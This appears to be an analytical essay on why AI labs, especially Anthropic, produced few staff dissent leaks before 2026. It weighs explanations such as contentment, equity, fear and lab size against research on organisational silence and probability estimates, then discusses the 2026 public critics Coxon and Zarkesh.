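Anthropic had a reputation for silence until 2026. In February of that year, the software engineer Steve Yegge called the company "unusually impenetrable" in his essay *The Anthropic Hive Mind*. He based this on long conversations over four months with nearly 40 of its people, including co-founders and executives, and he described the essay as a collection of hunches. His evidence is about how guarded people seemed, not how often they leaked. It is also slightly odd evidence for secrecy, since all of these people talked to him.

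Google DeepMind's reputation rests on even less evidence, mainly its absence from lists such as AIWI's 16 stories. But in August 2024 TIME reported that nearly 200 of its staff, about 5% of the lab, had signed an internal letter asking it to drop its military contracts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that around 300 of its London staff were trying to join a union, partly over the same issue. Reporters learned of both from people inside the lab, so DeepMind's staff do leak, though perhaps less than OpenAI's.

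The third lab is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that it had about 20 employees, discouraged them from naming the company on LinkedIn, and asked job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. Silence from so few people means very little. At the rates assumed for the imaginary discontented lab, where one employee in five has a serious grievance, a company of 20 would have a 96% chance of going a year without a published leak. Even if all 20 employees had a grievance, the chance would be 82%.

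### Nine explanations for a quiet lab

Contentment is only one possible reason for few leaks. The table lists nine, with the evidence that would help to separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Former staff still praise the lab years later | Former staff describe objections they held for a long time |
| Working channels | The lab publishes what staff reported and what changed | Former staff say managers ignored repeated warnings |
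| Like-minded hiring | Leaks increase as the lab hires more widely | The lab stays quiet after hiring very different people |
| Equity | Criticism increases once people can sell their shares | People criticise the lab while they have a lot to lose |
| Fear | People talk only anonymously or after leaving | Current staff criticise leaders by name and keep their jobs |
| Contract terms | Former staff speak up once the lab releases them | Former staff who signed nothing are just as quiet |
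| Compartmentalised work | Only widely shared information leaks | Staff with wide access are just as quiet |
| Small size | Leaks increase in step with headcount | The lab stays quiet after growing tenfold |
| Little press interest | Stories appear once a specialist reporter covers the lab | Specialist reporters look hard and find little |

The first two are good news about a lab. Like-minded hiring could be good or bad, and the rest give an outsider no reassurance. Several can be true at once, and there is some evidence on six of them at Anthropic.

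In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire compared how long staff stay at AI labs. According to *#2 AI Labs*, which reproduces its findings, 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier stayed through their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic and DeepMind, the two labs known for leaking less, also kept more of their staff. This fits the Brazilian survey, where people willing to quit were also more willing to use covert methods.

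Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and departures can cause leaks directly. For every 1,000 people hired, OpenAI would have 330 former employees after two years and Anthropic would have 200, so reporters would have more former OpenAI employees to call even if both groups were equally willing to talk.

People may also stay for the money. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse. This suggests that Anthropic attracted people as well as keeping them, though part of the attraction may have been shares that looked likely to rise faster. All these figures describe people hired by about mid-2023, when Anthropic was a small fraction of its present size.

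**Like-minded hiring.** Dario Amodei credited Anthropic's retention to its purpose. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that when Meta was offering AI researchers enormous salaries in 2025, he said it was trying to buy something that money couldn't buy, "alignment with the mission". As chief executive, he has an interest in saying so, but the company's early hiring gives the claim some support. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the first employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Manthorpe, in *Notes on Anthropic*, thought the company was unusual in holding actual beliefs, on subjects from geopolitics to the control of information.

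People who share their leaders' beliefs have less to object to. They may also find it harder to object, because they would be disagreeing with their friends about something that matters to all of them. Yegge heard from staff that the group gently pushes out anyone who doesn't fit. A critic quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic is under pressure to *appear* faithful to its staff's values so that they stay loyal. If so, employees may be content because they don't know what their leaders are doing.

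Yegge wrote that employees kept quiet because they knew they would become extremely rich if they did. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made hundreds of them millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). Insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares. If equity was the main reason for the silence, criticism of Anthropic should increase noticeably during 2027.

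In the summer of 2024, a few weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, someone claimed online that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Some current and former employees replied that they had signed nothing like that. In July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed part of the claim. He said Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that it would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

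A secret promise to stay silent distorts the evidence that outsiders get. Suppose ten people leave a lab, four of them sign such a promise, and someone publicly asks all ten whether they are bound to silence. The six who didn't sign can truthfully say no, but the four who did can't answer, so outsiders see only denials.

Still, the agreements probably explain little of Anthropic's quiet. Companies mostly pay severance to people they dismiss, so the terms would not have covered current staff in the United States or most people who resigned. Anthropic also stayed fairly quiet for well over a year after it dropped the terms.

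Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI in its early years and drew less press interest, which would have kept its leak count low whatever its staff thought. Size also matters when interpreting the later criticism, because the company grew very quickly just before its critics appeared.

### Research on employee silence

Most research on employee silence is about people who keep concerns from their boss, not from the press, but it shows how often people in ordinary workplaces say nothing, and why.

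In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence tends to come from the organisation as a whole rather than from timid individuals. In their theory, it starts with managers who dislike bad news and believe that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers keep decisions at the top, rarely ask for criticism and react badly to it. Employees compare experiences and come to share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. New recruits learn this from colleagues without testing it themselves.

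The 2000 article presented a theory without data. Three years later Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, based on interviews with 40 employees. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. About 28% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would do no good, and 23% feared punishment.

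The 85% is less alarming than it sounds, because a single episode was enough to count, and 40 interviews can't show how common silence is in general. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful. Fear of punishment came fourth, behind two worries about what other people would think. So staff might stay silent even at a friendly lab that would never dismiss anyone for speaking up, particularly if they admire each other.

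#### Better-led wards, more reported errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), by Amy Edmondson, now at Harvard Business School, is the best-known warning against treating a low number of reports as good news. She studied medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. Investigators identified errors from patients' charts and what staff told them, and nurses filled in a questionnaire about their unit and its manager. Edmondson expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes.

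Instead, she found that units whose nurses rated their managers more highly tended to have more detected errors. The rates ranged from about two to about 24 per 1,000 patient-days. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others expected blame. The more open units generally had more detected errors. Edmondson concluded that good leadership had probably made people more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them.

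Suppose staff in an open unit make 20 errors and report 90% of them, while staff in a unit where people are afraid to speak up make 40 and report 10%. The hospital hears about 18 errors from the first unit and four from the second. If it rewarded the second unit for its record, it would be rewarding staff for being afraid to report errors. The actual sample of eight units was very small, though, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them.

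At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to an error report is a message to a manager or a hotline, not a leak. Edmondson's result therefore suggests that a lab's board should worry if the hotline never receives a report. It also suggests that it is reassuring when staff raise many concerns inside the lab and few outside it. A lab where staff raise few concerns in either place is much harder to judge. Outsiders usually can't tell these two kinds of lab apart because almost no lab publishes how many concerns its staff raise.

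#### Private opinions and sudden waves

The economist Timur Kuran studied how people hide their opinions because of social pressure, mainly in politics. He called this preference falsification. *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, cites a survey of East Germans taken just after their revolution. Only 5% said they had expected it a year earlier, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. When everyone hides an opinion, even the people who hold it underestimate how many others share it.

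Kuran also showed how a tiny change can end the silence. Imagine ten researchers who all think their lab is reckless. The first will say so regardless of what the others do. The second and third will each speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth never speaks. Only the first talks, because the second through ninth all need at least two others to speak before them. If the second needed only one, the second would speak too, and the third through ninth would follow in turn.

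Suppose the second researcher becomes slightly braver and needs only one other critic before speaking out. That researcher speaks, which prompts the third to speak, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are criticising the lab. Their opinions of the lab haven't changed, but an outsider who saw one critic in June and nine in July would naturally assume that the lab had done something terrible in between.

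Likewise, when one employee criticizes a lab, an outsider can't tell whether nobody else agrees or eight colleagues agree and are waiting for others to speak up.

### When few complaints mean that threats are working

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel formally model fear in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an agent, such as a manager, may be misbehaving. A monitor, such as an employee, knows whether this is so. A principal, such as a board, wants to stop the misbehaviour but can't verify the employee's report.

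The board first decides how it will respond to reports. The manager then decides whether to misbehave, and can threaten to punish the employee if the board intervenes. The employee decides what to report. The manager sees whether the board intervenes, but never sees the report.

A board that acts on every complaint, and only on complaints, exposes the employee who complains. Suppose only one employee knows what the manager did. Even if there is just a 10% chance that this person complains, an investigation would make the manager certain of who caused it, so a threat of retaliation keeps the employee quiet. The board then sees no complaints and may conclude that all is well.

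If the board also investigates 30% of managers about whom it has heard nothing, a manager under investigation can no longer be sure that the employee complained. Out of 100 managers, the board investigates ten because of a complaint and 27 of the other 90 at random, so the chance that an investigation came from a complaint is only 10 in 37, or about 27%. Punishing the employee would usually mean punishing someone who had said nothing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that a board should respond to complaints, but not so predictably that its response identifies the person who complained.

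In their model, a manager who does nothing wrong generates no complaints, but neither does one who misbehaves and threatens people effectively, so the number of complaints alone can't distinguish them. The principal can learn more by changing how well it protects people who report. If reports jump when protection improves, fear was keeping people from reporting.

Chassang later tested this with Laura Boudreau and other colleagues in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by phone about how their managers treated them. In one version, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint could not prove that the worker had complained. The researchers knew how large that share was and could correct for it. Reports of physical harassment were 290% higher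 than in the ordinary survey, reports of sexual harassment 271% higher and reports of threats 45% higher. The ordinary survey had missed most of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report with better protection.

AI researchers are far better paid than garment workers and can find other jobs more easily, so they probably withhold a smaller share of their concerns out of fear. But nobody outside a lab can know that without a similar test, which only the lab can run.

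### How much should a quiet year reassure an outsider?

The method for weighing a clue also works when the clue is that nothing happened. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's staff have a serious concern they are hiding from the public. A year passes without a dissent leak or a critical resignation. The outsider guesses that a year this quiet has a 60% chance of happening if the concern exists and a 90% chance if it doesn't.

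Out of 100 labs like this, 30 would have a serious concern, and 18 of those would be quiet. Of the other 70, 63 would be quiet. So 18 of the 81 quiet labs, or 22%, would have a hidden concern. The quiet year has lowered the estimate modestly, from 30% to 22%.

After a crackdown on leaks, employees are likely to stay quiet whether or not they have a serious concern. If the chance of silence is 85% when there is a serious concern and 95% when there isn't, then silence lowers a 30% estimate that there is one only to 28%.

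| | Ordinary year | After a crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of quiet if there is a serious concern | 60% | 85% |
| Chance of quiet if there is none | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of a serious concern after a quiet year | 22% | 28% |
| Chance of a serious concern after a year that isn't quiet | 63% | 56% |

Silence is weaker evidence than noise in both columns because, under these guesses, any lab is normally quiet. In an ordinary year, silence lowers the estimate by eight percentage points, while noise raises it by 33.

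Several quiet years may not be much more reassuring than one, because the years aren't independent. An employee who kept quiet last year because of unvested shares or a frightening boss will probably keep quiet this year for the same reason. If each year were a fresh test, the estimate would fall from 22% after one quiet year to 16% after two and 11% after three. If one lasting cause accounts for the whole silence, the estimate stays at 22% even after three years.

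Silence can even be a bad sign. Suppose leaders intimidate staff only when they have something to hide, and do it so effectively that the chance of a quiet year is 95% if there is a serious concern and 90% if there isn't. A quiet year then raises the estimated chance of a serious concern from 30% to 31%. The increase is trivial, but its direction matches the point Chassang and Padró i Miquel make about complaints. Silence shouldn't reassure an outsider who suspects effective intimidation.

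All these percentages are guesses. Someone who thought a serious concern would almost always leak could reasonably be more reassured by silence. If the chance of a quiet year despite a serious concern were 20% instead of 60%, one quiet year would lower the estimate to 9%. The most important question is therefore whether people with serious concerns usually talk, and Anthropic's staff provided some evidence on it in 2026.

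### Anthropic's critics in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that he was leaving because the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing toward AI that improves itself. He had been at Anthropic for four months, not the three years stated in Fortune's headline, which covered his time at both companies.

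That makes him a poor witness to Anthropic's earlier culture, but a fairly credible one about his own motives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His dissent is an objection to where the company is going, rather than a complaint about an ignored warning or a broken promise.

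Amodei played down even that. When a television interviewer asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans, he turned to the resignation and said Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), an essay highly critical of the company, Coxon rejected this reading almost at once.

Two current employees agreed with Coxon within hours. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems, added that senior employees tended to be more worried.

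Two team leaders at Anthropic posted in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest. They would have been unlikely to do that in a lab where people expected punishment for speaking, so their posts are decent evidence against fear as the main explanation for Anthropic's quiet. But both were senior, and they endorsed a view that Anthropic's leaders already held. Saying at Anthropic that AI might kill everyone is much easier than saying that Anthropic should therefore stop building it, and the posts don't show whether a junior engineer would feel safe saying the latter.

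Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully for the press and "express fear privately". That sounds like the hidden opinions Kuran describes. But if Marks is right about seniority, the people softening their views were mostly leaders talking to the public, not staff hiding disagreement from leaders.

#### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh is a better witness to the earlier period. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. He said nothing publicly about his reasons until 26 November, when he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). In it, he explains that he left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

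Zarkesh argued that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. It justifies building more powerful AI by saying that it can't trust anyone else to be in front, and this justification weakens as its rivals look better. He thought that individuals were affected too. People who had joined to do good found it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and he didn't realise how much this had shaped his own thinking until he had left. He also praised Anthropic's safety research and its recent sacrifices, so the letter would be hard to dismiss as a grudge.

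The letter adds a tenth explanation to the nine in the table, which is that an employee may be silent because the objection hasn't fully formed. Kuran's East Germans hid opinions they already held. Zarkesh had doubts while he worked at Anthropic, but he became much more convinced of them after hundreds of conversations with people outside. An anonymous survey, even one as well protected as the survey in Bangladesh, would have picked up only the doubts he had at the time.

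"Not many people leave Anthropic," he wrote, so few people had been through the same change of perspective. If that is right, high retention could itself reduce criticism by keeping people among colleagues who agree with them. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, notes that he used to call the culture a "hive mind" while he was there. Yegge had heard the same phrase from other staff, but most seemed to mean it kindly.

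Readers could make too much of one letter. Former members of any close group may later decide that it had too much influence on their thinking, and someone who spends three months talking to a company's critics and competitors will hear a lot of criticism. Zarkesh's new friends could also be biased.

#### Reports on new hires and the share offering

Amodei seems to have worried about the opposite, that too many new employees did not share the company's beliefs. In August 2026 Axios, citing one source, reported that he was concerned people were joining for the money. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, repeated this under a headline that goes far beyond the report. Later that month Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, wrote that the company was asking job candidates what they would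 do if its stock fell to zero.

The single source could have been a worried insider, but the story might also have been planted, since it flatters the chief executive by portraying him as caring more about the mission than about money. Either way, the story is evidence about management's view, not about the staff. If Amodei does hold that view, it is close to one that Morrison and Milliken thought produced silence, because leaders who consider employees self-interested tend to discount what they say.

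Nolan had better sources on Anthropic's culture: three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. They told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to stay focused on safety as it grew past 5,000 employees. On the day its shares began trading, Coxon was outside its headquarters with more than 100 protesters.

### Hidden dissent, or a changed company?

Anthropic's critics may have appeared in 2026 because its staff had held the same objections for years and kept them quiet, or because the company had changed and given them something new to object to. If staff had been keeping their objections quiet, outsiders were wrong to find the company's silence reassuring.

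Critics point to many changes at Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed those from the previous year, and Mowshowitz reprints his list. It includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Zarkesh described a longer drift. By his account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and finally came to see advancing it as desirable.

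Amodei disagreed that the strategy was new. He replied to Calvin that many of the items on the list followed from the company's approach of many years, staying at the frontier and showing rivals that it is possible to build AI responsibly. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the same period. If he is right, an employee who objected to the strategy in 2026 could have objected in 2023, so a change in strategy doesn't explain the earlier silence.

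Anthropic's growth could explain its public critics in 2026 even if staff were as contented as before, with no hidden dissent and no change of direction. Suppose that in any year one employee in 2,000 resigns and criticises the company in public. With 500 employees, there is a 78% chance that nobody does so in a given year. With 5,000, the chance falls to 8%, and two or three such resignations would be normal, which is consistent with the two by Coxon and Zarkesh.

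The timing of the individual cases offers a little evidence about the earlier silence at Anthropic. Coxon arrived in about May 2026, so his objections can't have been part of it. Zarkesh kept his doubts from the public while he worked there, but he describes them as growing while the company's policies shifted. Nolan's sources described a culture strained by growth, not one that had always been unhappy. These accounts fit a company that changed, and became much larger, better than one that had suppressed widespread dissent for years. But people who left in 2023 or 2024 would be better witnesses to that period, and few of them have spoken.

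Outsiders didn't learn of Zarkesh's doubts until three months after he left. Others may have shared them, although the anger in the staff chats that leaked in June was mostly aimed at the government. After a quiet year, an outsider could reasonably have put the chance of serious hidden concern at 22%, and would since have learned that this remaining risk was worth taking seriously.

Coxon and Zarkesh also wrote their criticism under their own names instead of leaking it, and they relied more on argument than on confidential facts. Anthropic still had no clear dissent leak by early December, so anyone who judged the company only by its leaks would have thought 2026 was another quiet year for dissent.
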